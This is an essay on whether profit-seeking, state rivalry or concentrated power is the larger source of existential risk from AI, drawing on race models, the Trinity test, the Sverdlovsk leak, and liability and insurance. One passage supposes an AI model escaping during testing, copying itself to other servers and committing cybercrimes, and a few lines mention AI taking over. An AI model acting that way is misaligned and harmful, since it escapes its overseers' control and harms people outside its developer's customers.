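The two models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters. In a contest between N equal players, a small extra effort by one player raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which falls as N grows because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In Polborn's earlier model, a player weighs this gain against all the danger it adds, since it dies if taking more risk than the others causes a catastrophe, however many others die too. As N grows, the player therefore has less to gain from extra risk, while the deterrent stays about the same.

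Now suppose instead that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A firm with nine equal rivals will probably not be the winner, so nine times out of ten its own safety work makes no difference to whether it survives. It counts only 1/N of the danger it would cause by winning carelessly. Dividing (N − 1)/N² by 1/N gives (N − 1)/N, which rises with the number of firms:

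| Players | Gain from an extra effort, if any player can cause the disaster | The same, if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The comparison is simpler than either model and leaves out the fixed pool, which gives each firm less to spend as the number of firms rises. But the same assumption makes a similar difference in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). If each laboratory contributes only its share of a fixed total danger, adding laboratories makes each of them race harder. If each instead adds a danger of its own that doesn't shrink as others join, the laboratories can slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

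It is an open question which assumption suits AI. Polborn's earlier model is closer to the truth if any company's system could escape and kill everyone, while the 2026 model is closer if the main danger comes from whichever system first becomes much more capable than people. The answer matters for the argument about profit because the hope of profit attracts more competitors.

### Racing at an expected loss

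Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a stronger version of this from the theory of real options, which studies when to make an irreversible investment. The usual advice is to wait if a mistake would do great harm. Tan argues that this advice does not hold when the mistake would harm every player equally.

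A simplified example shows why. Suppose deploying AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 100, and the first to deploy it safely gains 10. If your rival is certain to deploy when you don't, your expected loss from disaster is 30 either way. Deploying first adds an expected gain of 7 (0.7 × 10), so you deploy. If each side would lose 1,000 instead, the expected loss is 300 either way, and deploying first still adds 7. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. He uses the term "suicide region" for the situations in which players deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so. This region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because players still deploy in the same situations but expect a net loss in more of them.

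Tan means this to apply to states as well as companies, and he names autonomous weapons, weapons in space and synthetic biology as plausible examples. If he is right, neither a change of motive nor better evidence of the danger would help much.

But the result assumes that your rival will deploy even if you wait. If your rival would wait as long as you did, deploying in the first example would be worth 7 − 30, or −23, and waiting would be worth 0. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation could be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of being first. He replies that their players have not started racing, whereas in his model the rival is already speeding up.

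Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that rivals may hold back even after they have started. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. The further the firm goes beyond that point, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

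Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and by 10% if both held back to the pace of safety research. Racing together is then worse for both than holding back if it brings a risk equivalent to more than a 10% chance of disaster a year. Even then, a firm might want to race while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh show that at low levels of risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

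Here, contrary to Tan's result, a worse danger deters the firms, because a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by pausing. Restraint also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. If a firm can develop a system in secret for some time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain.

The main weakness in the claim that any competition would produce the same risk is that competition has different effects depending on how likely the players think a disaster is, how well they can watch each other, and whether one side's restraint makes the other safer. People who say that a race to AGI is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description, arguing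 that racing raises the risk to the racer as well as to everyone else, may win less than its supporters expect, and makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, even a purely selfish country may do better by holding back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, also disputes the comparison.

### Where profit comes back in

The models show that rivals can be extremely reckless without being greedy. Profit may still add to the risk, because it may help determine several things the models treat as fixed.

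One of these is the size of the prize. Suppose a company with a prize of 0.1 competes against a state with a prize of 0.3, and α is 10. The state sets the level of risk, and Polborn's formula gives a 39% chance of catastrophe. Replacing the company with a second state of the same kind would leave the chance at 39%, while replacing the state with a second company would cut it to 19%. If the company had the larger prize, the results would be reversed. So in this model, profit-seeking is a distinctive source of risk only when the profit-seeker is the most reckless player in the race. Whether that is true of AI companies depends on how much they and their possible replacements want to win, which can't be determined from the model.

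Profit may also affect how decisive an advantage is. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several commercial reasons why an early lead in AI may last:

- Users' questions and corrections provide data that improve a company's system, which then attracts more users.
- A company with a better system can use it to write code for the next one.
- Customers find it costly to leave an AI assistant that has learned their habits.

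Some of these advantages depend on selling to the public and would be less useful to a secret government project, but a government could also use one system to help build the next. RAND, the American research organisation, describes two views of how long an early lead in AGI would last. In the first, rivals imitate the leader and catch up, as they did with earlier technologies, while in the second, AGI is different enough that the leader could stay ahead for good. In Polborn's terms, α is much lower on the first view, and so is the danger, whoever is racing.

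Profit also affects the number of entrants, since private investment has probably brought companies into the race that would not otherwise exist. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed when they study the effect of adding firms. This isolates that effect, but it excludes the effect of profit on total resources. They do find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, although it can make the result either safer or more dangerous.

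A larger omission in most of these models is the harm to outsiders. Polborn's players each lose 1 in a catastrophe, which doesn't include the losses of the other eight billion people. If both players counted enough of those losses to make the total ten times as large, the prize would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 relative to the loss. With an α of 10, the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 19% to 2.4%. Concern for others can therefore make a race much safer, but every player needs to have it. Venkatesh's complaint about externalities thus applies to a race as well as to a monopoly. People racing for some reason other than their own gain might count more of the harm to outsiders, or less if they regarded harm to their enemies as a benefit.

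Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from an externality. The example has three laboratories and covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximises their joint gain would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap. The contest's share is smaller if the externality is removed first, and the average over the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average is 44%.

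The externality in these figures includes only the danger that each laboratory imposes on the other two. Gan acknowledges leaving out losses to everyone else, which the common rule also ignores. This omission qualifies the apparent result that competition matters more than the externality, at least when the danger is high. Gan also infers the strength of the contest rather than observing it. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, finds that impatience and the externality can explain only a small part of that speed, and attributes the rest to the contest. The 65% is therefore conditional on laboratories racing that hard for the reasons in the model.

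A model that leaves out the public also makes a single developer look safer than it is. In Polborn's model, a developer without rivals wins the prize however tight its restrictions are, so it has no reason to loosen them. But a real monopolist can often charge more for a more powerful product, which is why Alphabet releases its dangerous technology in Venkatesh's hypothetical example.

Choi and colleagues include both outsiders and a firm without rivals. A lone firm compares its profit with the damages it would have to pay if its product proved unsafe. Society compares the profit plus the benefit to customers with the whole of the harm. The firm releases its product when society would want it to only if

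(harm the firm does not pay for) / (damages it pays) = (benefit to customers) / (profit)

Suppose a firm with no rivals has a product that would bring it 10 and its customers 30 if safe, but do 400 of harm if unsafe. If the firm had to pay for 100 of that harm, the ratio of others' share to the firm's would be 3 for both the benefit and the harm. If the only options were to release the product or abandon it, the firm and society would both favour release as long as the chance that it was unsafe was below one in eleven. But if the firm had to pay only 20, it would release the product at any chance below one in three. At a 20% chance of harm, the firm could expect to gain 4 while society as a whole lost 48.

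Adding a competitor creates a separate problem. Choi and colleagues show that two firms may release too early, even when the law makes them pay the right amount in damages, because each wants the advantage of being first. Competition can also delay release. If private testing reveals little and the two products are likely to share the same faults, each firm may wait to learn from the other's public release.

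## The view that governments, militaries and concentrated power are the larger source

Governments built the first weapons that could kill on a global scale. The United States developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War, the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and both later built hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union also worked on turning anthrax and smallpox into weapons. The United States and Russia still hold about 88% of the world's nuclear weapons, according to *Existential Risks*, The Great Simplification's notes to an interview with the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp.

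Private contractors did much of the work on these weapons and profited from it. But officials decided what to build, and hardly anyone except a government would have bought it. People who think states are the larger source of existential risk conclude that removing the profit motive from a dangerous technology could leave the most dangerous developers in place. Whether they are right depends on what drove the state projects, who bore the risk, and what a company would have done instead.

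### The decision to test the atomic bomb

In 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer's group had realised that the bomb might be hot enough to fuse hydrogen in the sea or nitrogen in the air. If the fusion sustained itself, it would burn up the planet. Compton wrote in his memoir, quoted by Polborn, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But both men feared that German scientists were building a bomb for Hitler. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to press ahead while trying to work out how large the risk was.

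Fusion can spread through a gas only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The physicist Hans Bethe estimated that neither the temperature nor the pressure of the first explosion would be high enough, but according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei react. In an explanation that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online after his death, Bethe (2020) compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star. Reactions would be rarer around the bomb, and even in the sun protons react with carbon so slowly that the carbon would last several million years.

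The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of igniting the planet. The project would go ahead only if the risk was below that, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. In both *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the science journalist John Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times as strict.

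After the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Some of his colleagues were less certain at the time. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recounted that Enrico Fermi joked on the drive to the test that ignition would take a miracle, and that he put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent.

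Polborn thinks it was fantasy to calculate the chance so exactly. In any given model of the explosion, the air either ignites or doesn't, so the risk depends on the chance of having chosen the wrong model. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of ignition if they had. That would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times Compton's limit. Bomb designers did make such mistakes. An early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated because they had wrongly treated one ingredient of the fuel as nearly inert.

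The original motive was military rivalry with Germany, but Germany was weaker than the Americans feared and never came close to building a bomb. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Germany had already surrendered when the Americans carried out the test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and officials wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

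Everyone on Earth bore the risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, and almost nobody knew about it. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. People near the site also bore the fallout. Calloway's *5:30 A.M. July 16, 1945* describes a man named Wrye whose whiskers stopped growing that summer and came back white a few months later. Cattle in the area grew white hair along one side.

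A company would probably not have started the project, since it could have recovered the cost only by selling the bomb to a government. If it had reached the test, it would have had less to gain than a country at war. On Venkatesh's reasoning, it would also have considered fewer of the people at risk, because a company considers its shareholders' lives, while the American government would have considered about 140 million citizens, or 6% of humanity. The government went ahead anyway because it had so much more to gain. In this case the military motive was the distinctive source of the risk, and profit would have been a weaker reason to take it.

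### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed people downwind who breathed them in. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Estimates of the death toll range from the sixties to about 105, the figure that Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet bioweapons programme, says he was given. Sheep are more susceptible than people, and The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* mentions reports of infected sheep up to thirty miles away.

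The government blamed bad meat for more than a decade. In the early 1990s Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the accident and let in foreign scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson. Meselson's team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. Some Russian officials still defend the old explanation.

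The motive was military here too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme, partly because its officials suspected that the Americans were also cheating. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. As with the German bomb, a government feared that its rival was doing much more than it was, and took risks to keep up. Secrecy helps to explain both mistakes, because neither side could easily check what the other had stopped doing.

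The people of Sverdlovsk bore the risk without knowing what the laboratory made, and a warning about meat did not protect them from inhaling spores. The harm was limited because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, but the programme's smallpox could have spread around the world.

Soviet officials covered up the harm from two nuclear disasters. According to Window on Eurasia (2025), after an explosion at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym in 1957, they lied about what had happened and sent workers to other plants before doctors could diagnose their illnesses, so that any deaths would appear in those plants' figures. They also made the people who had cleaned up sign 25-year non-disclosure agreements. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, officials claimed that radiation had harmed only the two dozen firefighters it had killed. According to an article published by the American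 Association of University Professors, they also told foreign scientists who wanted to study the health effects that no help was needed.

A company making anthrax vaccine would handle the same bacterium and might also neglect its air filters to save money. But it would have no reason to produce large quantities of spores for people to inhale. In a country with independent courts, people harmed by a leak could sue the company. It might try to hide the leak, but it couldn't order hospitals, newspapers and the police to help. The Soviet government could, so it had less to fear from being careless.

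### Whether the economic system matters

When Lovely posted a summary of his Jacobin essay online, one reader responded with the example of the Soviet Union, which was not capitalist but developed nuclear and biological weapons. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. The reader saw no sign that it had developed technology more safely than capitalist countries, and cited Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl.

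The same reader pointed to China, probably the second most capable country in AI. Its government sets many of the industry's priorities and directs or provides some of the investment. It wants security, control, economic growth and an advantage over its rivals, and it would still want them without a market economy. Lovely acknowledged that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to him in an interview, that socialist societies would also be under strong pressure to build AGI.

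But Lovely thought that companies would pursue AGI more aggressively than governments, because companies try to maximise profit and AGI would cut labour costs. A government has to balance economic growth and military advantage against stability, popular support and its reputation abroad. AGI might help with growth and military advantage but weaken stability and popular support. Lovely also expected governments to be more willing to pay for reducing the risk, whereas companies would pass it on to everyone else. He had seen claims that China's leaders were more interested in narrower tools, such as facial recognition, than in AGI, but he hadn't looked into them closely.

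A second reader, who mostly approves of capitalism, gave another reason to think it speeds up AI. Progress in AI requires enormous numbers of computers, and under capitalism the people who buy them keep the returns. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of national income on computers, but the officials might gain little more from it than anyone else. The first reader agreed that capitalism probably makes AI advance faster, but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system a useful way to think about existential risk.

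The disagreement is mainly about the size of profit-seeking's effect, which neither the Soviet nor the Chinese example can settle. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership and still ran extremely dangerous projects. But it was in an arms race with a capitalist country, so its record doesn't show what would have happened in a world without capitalism. A list of Soviet accidents also can't show whether Soviet laboratories were more or less careful than others unless it is compared with accidents elsewhere. China is even weaker evidence, because its AI companies also seek profit.

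Lovely's reply works best for projects the public knows about. The Soviet government cared about stability and its reputation abroad, and it protected both by lying about Sverdlovsk. The interests Lovely expects to restrain a government can therefore lead it to hide a danger instead of reducing it.

### Totalitarianism as a catastrophe in itself

In his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan describes totalitarian governments as trying to remake human behaviour by force. They typically have an official ideology and a single party, and they use police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy to impose them. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

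Caplan argues that totalitarian governments also make other catastrophes more likely, because people are afraid that reporting a looming disaster will make them appear disloyal. For example, Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But totalitarian governments can be very effective when brute force is enough, and Stalin got nuclear weapons quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the economy. Caplan concludes that these governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously. Their ability to mobilise a whole country can also increase existential risk if they use it to build something dangerous.

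The worst case would be a totalitarian government that never ended. Twentieth-century totalitarian governments were most secure when they treated people worst, and several lost their grip only after a leader died and a milder one took over. The new leaders had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government could cut off contact with those countries, but it would then fall behind them in wealth and weapons. If one totalitarian state ruled the whole world, it would have no rivals to fall behind, and its leaders would have no better society to compare it with. New technology could also help such a state survive. For instance, brain scans could expose doubters within the party, or medical treatments could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

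Caplan gave his own probabilities that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He admitted that they involved a good deal of guesswork.

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further assumption | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
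| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply that he gave the world at most a 20% chance of becoming one country, because 25% of 20% is 5%. The risk he describes therefore comes mainly from political unification. In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. If an early lead in AGI could last, as some people now expect, his estimate would have to be higher.

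Profit still contributes to the risk in this view. Caplan thinks it is very hard to stop the development of any technology that people want to buy, including advances in genetics and brain research that a dictator could use, so companies would create some of the tools that governments misused. But he trusts individual buyers more than officials. Parents choosing their children's genes would want many different traits, whereas a government might want only obedience.

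After reading the whole collection, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that worried him. He doubted that AI, nanotechnology or any of the others was more likely to kill his readers than air travel. Because he thinks the danger from AI is small, he can more easily rank governments first. Someone who thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons could accept everything he says about totalitarianism and still worry more about companies.

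### Small groups with unchecked power

Luke Kemp, who works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), thinks the dangerous groups include both companies and parts of governments. In a BBC Future article, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, which CSER quotes him as calling "secretive, unchecked, power". *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr, 2025) quotes Kemp's list of these "agents of doom": the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

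One reason to think that governments, militaries and other powerful institutions are the larger source of risk is that causing a global catastrophe takes enormous resources. *Who shapes global risk*, a research survey, describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a bioterrorist must think of a weapon, make and test it, avoid capture, and produce enough to reach the whole world. If a lone attacker has a 10% chance of completing each step and a powerful institution has an 80% chance, the attacker succeeds one time in 10,000 and the institution about 41 times in 100. It would take about 4,100 lone attackers to produce as many successes, on average, as one attempt by the institution.

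Those figures concern ability, and institutions rarely want to kill everyone. But people who want to may also be rarer than they appear. Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that writers often describe as trying to end the world. He concluded that they expected other people's nuclear weapons to do that, and that they hoped to survive and rule Japan. Gary Ackerman and Zachary Kallenborn searched for groups with both the desire and the means to cause extinction and found none.

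In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp extends his argument to the past 5,000 years and more than 400 societies. He uses "Goliath" for what others call a civilisation, a society in which one group uses violence to monopolise a territory's resources. In his account, a few unusually narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic people compete for wealth, weapons and status. As they take more from everyone else, society becomes more fragile, until a war, a disease or a change in climate brings it down. The Tyee (2025) reports that Kemp regards great cities and monuments as the ego trips of "gangsters and racketeers". He thinks that past collapses often left ordinary people better off, but that a collapse now would be much worse because most people depend on global supply chains and their rulers have nuclear weapons.

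Kemp's view explains concealment better than the rival views do. A Soviet official who hid an anthrax leak wasn't protecting profits. Competition would explain why he hid a weapon from the Americans, but not why he misled the people it was making ill. Chemical and fossil fuel companies also knew for years that their products caused harm, while the public did not. In each case, a small group benefited from keeping other people ignorant and had the power to do so. The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb followed a similar pattern. In 1949 Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi advised the American government that the bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The argument took place largely in secret, so most of the people the weapon would endanger had no part in it.

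Kemp, however, mostly combines the rival explanations of motive. He told an interviewer that these groups were "competing for profit and power", and *Who shapes global risk* similarly attributes their behaviour to a profit motive and competition. He also adds the personality of the leaders, but this does not fit the Trinity test very well, since Compton was apparently horrified by the thought of destroying the world and still helped to build the bomb.

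The concentration of risk in a few hands may also have a simpler explanation, which is that only powerful groups have been able to afford weapons that can kill on a global scale. This would explain who was able to create the danger, but not why they did. If engineered viruses became cheap, spreading power among more groups would give more of them the means to cause a disaster. Climate change fits Kemp's description less well than nuclear weapons do, because although the ten largest emitting countries produce over two-thirds of the world's emissions, hundreds of millions of people in them burn the fuel.

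If unchecked power is the problem, decisions should become safer when the people at risk have a say. Kemp suggests that a citizens' jury would not have let fossil fuel companies hide their own research, and he is probably right. The notes to his interview also cite surveys in which 61% of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons and a majority wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons worldwide. But people give up nothing by saying so in a survey. An American jury in 1945 might well have voted to go ahead if told that the bomb might end the war and that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

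AI companies are a harder case for Kemp because they are fairly open about the danger. The Great Simplification notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If the companies announce the risk themselves, secrecy can't be the main problem, but lack of accountability could be, since most people who hear these warnings can't stop the work. On that view, moving AI development from companies to a secret government project would remove the shareholders without making anyone safer.

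## The view that markets restrain danger, and the view that motive matters little

Removing the shareholders could make AI more dangerous if the fear of losing their money helps keep a company careful. A company whose product hurts people may lose customers, employees and insurance cover, and its victims can sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive for AI companies to look for risks and build protections before release. A secret government laboratory has no customers to lose, and people are unlikely to sue it if they don't know what it makes.

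### What customers, courts and insurers can do

Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks buyers already reward safety. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she says in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compares Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. A film of a dummy flying through a car window is alarming, but people may be more inclined to buy the car if they learn that the manufacturer then improved it. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, her brother and co-founder Dario argues that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety.

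Business customers seem to care about safety. Kahn writes in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business in late 2025, and Fortune (2026) also reports that this focus reassured corporate buyers.

But crash tests mainly protect the people inside the car, who often paid for it. Buyers have less reason to pay for the safety of pedestrians. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the same distinction for AI. If a company's AI agent writes faulty code that shuts down a customer's systems, the customer can switch to a competitor. If a model escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits cybercrimes, the victims may never have bought anything from its developer. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that market forces do much more to prevent the first kind of accident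 than the second.

Customers might buy from a company that risked human extinction, even though they would die too. An economist who wrote a free-market microeconomics textbook explains why with the example of a noisy bakery. Everyone might prefer all bakeries to be quiet, but one person's purchase makes almost no difference to the noise, so he buys the cheaper bread from a noisy one. Similarly, a business that switches to a safer AI supplier pays the whole cost of switching but reduces the danger to humanity very slightly.

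The courts can help people who were never customers. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, points out that AI developers already owe a duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. If they are negligent and their systems injure someone or damage property, they may have to pay. Some businesses are already suing them over financial losses. Wolf River Electric, an American solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million over false search results that it blames for $24 million in lost sales in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

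Insurers can restrain a company before anyone sues. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers without insurance. Insurers also profit from preventing accidents, since they then pay fewer claims. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded when electricity created new fire hazards.

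An insurer can sometimes correct an externality. A homeowner who makes his house fire-resistant also protects his neighbours, who pay him nothing for it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood gains from the safety of every house. Because the insurer bears most of the losses, its pursuit of profit makes people safer.

No insurer is in that position for an AI catastrophe. Trout estimates that the most cover any company can buy is below $20 billion, and says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Another article from LawAI argues that insurers are unlikely to be able to model many of the most serious AI risks, or to make developers do much about them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) raises similar doubts, based on the history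 of insurance against cyberattacks. Some insurers are reluctant to cover even ordinary mistakes. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for errors by AI agents and chatbots.

### The limit on what owners can lose

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the point where it runs out of money. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a project that would earn it $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, or twenty times the earnings. But the shareholders can lose only their firm, so their expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The project leaves them $40 billion better off on average, so the firm goes ahead.

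The table shows how the shareholders' expected loss changes with the size of the disaster, assuming its probability stays at 1% and the courts make the firm pay all it can.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm to everyone | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
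| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

For a disaster that does up to $1 trillion of harm, the law works as its defenders hope, because the shareholders' expected loss equals the expected harm. Above that amount, a worse disaster costs them nothing extra. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, they would approve the project at any chance of disaster below 5%, even though the expected harm exceeds the project's earnings at any chance above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

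*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who describes the same problem using Anthropic as an example. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth only $800 billion. He thinks Anthropic has little incentive to avoid such a catastrophe if doing so is costly now.

Baker replies that the incentive is substantial but too small. He assumes that a company like this would be bankrupt after paying $400 billion, since much of its value would vanish in the crisis. If the chance of the attack is one in 10,000, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. Baker also assumes that the first dollars spent on safety do the most good. On these assumptions, the company would spend $13.3 million on safety, while society would want it to spend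 $35.2 million. This difference is much smaller than the difference in what each stands to lose, but the company's spending would still leave the chance of disaster more than ten times as high as society would choose.

Trout, by contrast, finds little evidence that the largest AI developers could not pay for the harm they cause. He avoids guessing how large that harm might be and considers only amounts commercial insurers could cover. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay $20 billion, so his finding is compatible with Ball's worry about $5 trillion.

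The threat of a lawsuit also matters less to a company that may fail anyway. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs a firm's owners their future profits as well as its current assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to the firm's survival, it may take more care than society would want. If weak profits are the main threat, it will spend less on safety, because that spending brings bankruptcy closer. An AI start-up that needs a successful product before its money runs out is in the second situation. According to a second Lawfare article, the rewards for being first also give developers a reason to underinvest in safety.

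Courts could get around the limit by punishing companies for smaller accidents. Under a proposal published by LawAI, punitive damages would take account of catastrophes too large to insure, so a court could charge a company for the disaster it had risked as well as the harm it had done. If the project in the invented example also had a 10% chance of a minor accident, after which a court would take the whole firm, the shareholders' expected loss would rise by $100 billion and they would reject the project. But this works only if a minor accident is likely to come first. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, which would be very difficult, according to the proposal itself.

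### Whether owners would risk their own lives

Limited liability protects the owners' other property but not their lives. If the disaster in the invented example were extinction, an investor with $100,000 in the firm would be accepting a 1% chance of death for an average gain of $4,000. Most people would refuse. The economist Charles Jones finds that even completely selfish people should be willing to spend a lot to avoid such a risk. In his main calculation, reported in the Australian Treasury lecture, they would spend more than 8% of national income each year to reduce the existential risk from AI.

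This is probably the best defence of the market against the example, but it applies only to disasters that would kill the owners. A cyberattack or a pandemic might do $100 trillion of harm and leave most of the owners alive.

Whether owners hold back also depends on how dangerous they believe a system is. Suppose ten founders estimate the chance that the same system would kill everyone, and the true figure is 1%. Nine might get it roughly right and refuse to build the system, while the tenth thinks the chance is one in a million and goes ahead. Economists call a related problem the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Trout expects both the winner's curse and overconfidence to be common in an industry with so many young companies.

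Even an owner with accurate beliefs may gain no safety by holding back if he expects a rival to build the system anyway, as in Tan's race model. And a few influential people may not regard human extinction as a disaster. Lovely reports that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution".

Self-preservation is also a poor guide when the risk is small. An investor might accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for a modest profit, as people do when they drive to work. Like Alphabet's shareholders in Venkatesh's example, he would not count the same risk to everyone else.

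### Whether people can refuse the danger

Walter Donway, writing for Econlib, defends markets by arguing that companies developing AGI can offer their products at competitive prices but cannot force anyone to buy them. He was replying to the writer Evgeny Morozov, who had called the free-market ideology behind AGI an existential threat. Donway credits private enterprise with supplying transport, food and medicines on a scale unknown to earlier generations. He also blames the 2008 financial crisis on the government for keeping money cheap and encouraging bad mortgages. Venkatesh, by contrast, uses Citigroup's part in the crisis as an example of what shareholders do to a cautious manager.

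Donway sets aside the possibility that AI might take over the world, so his argument does not directly address extinction. It also doesn't extend to extinction, because a person who declines to buy a system can still be killed by one that someone else bought.

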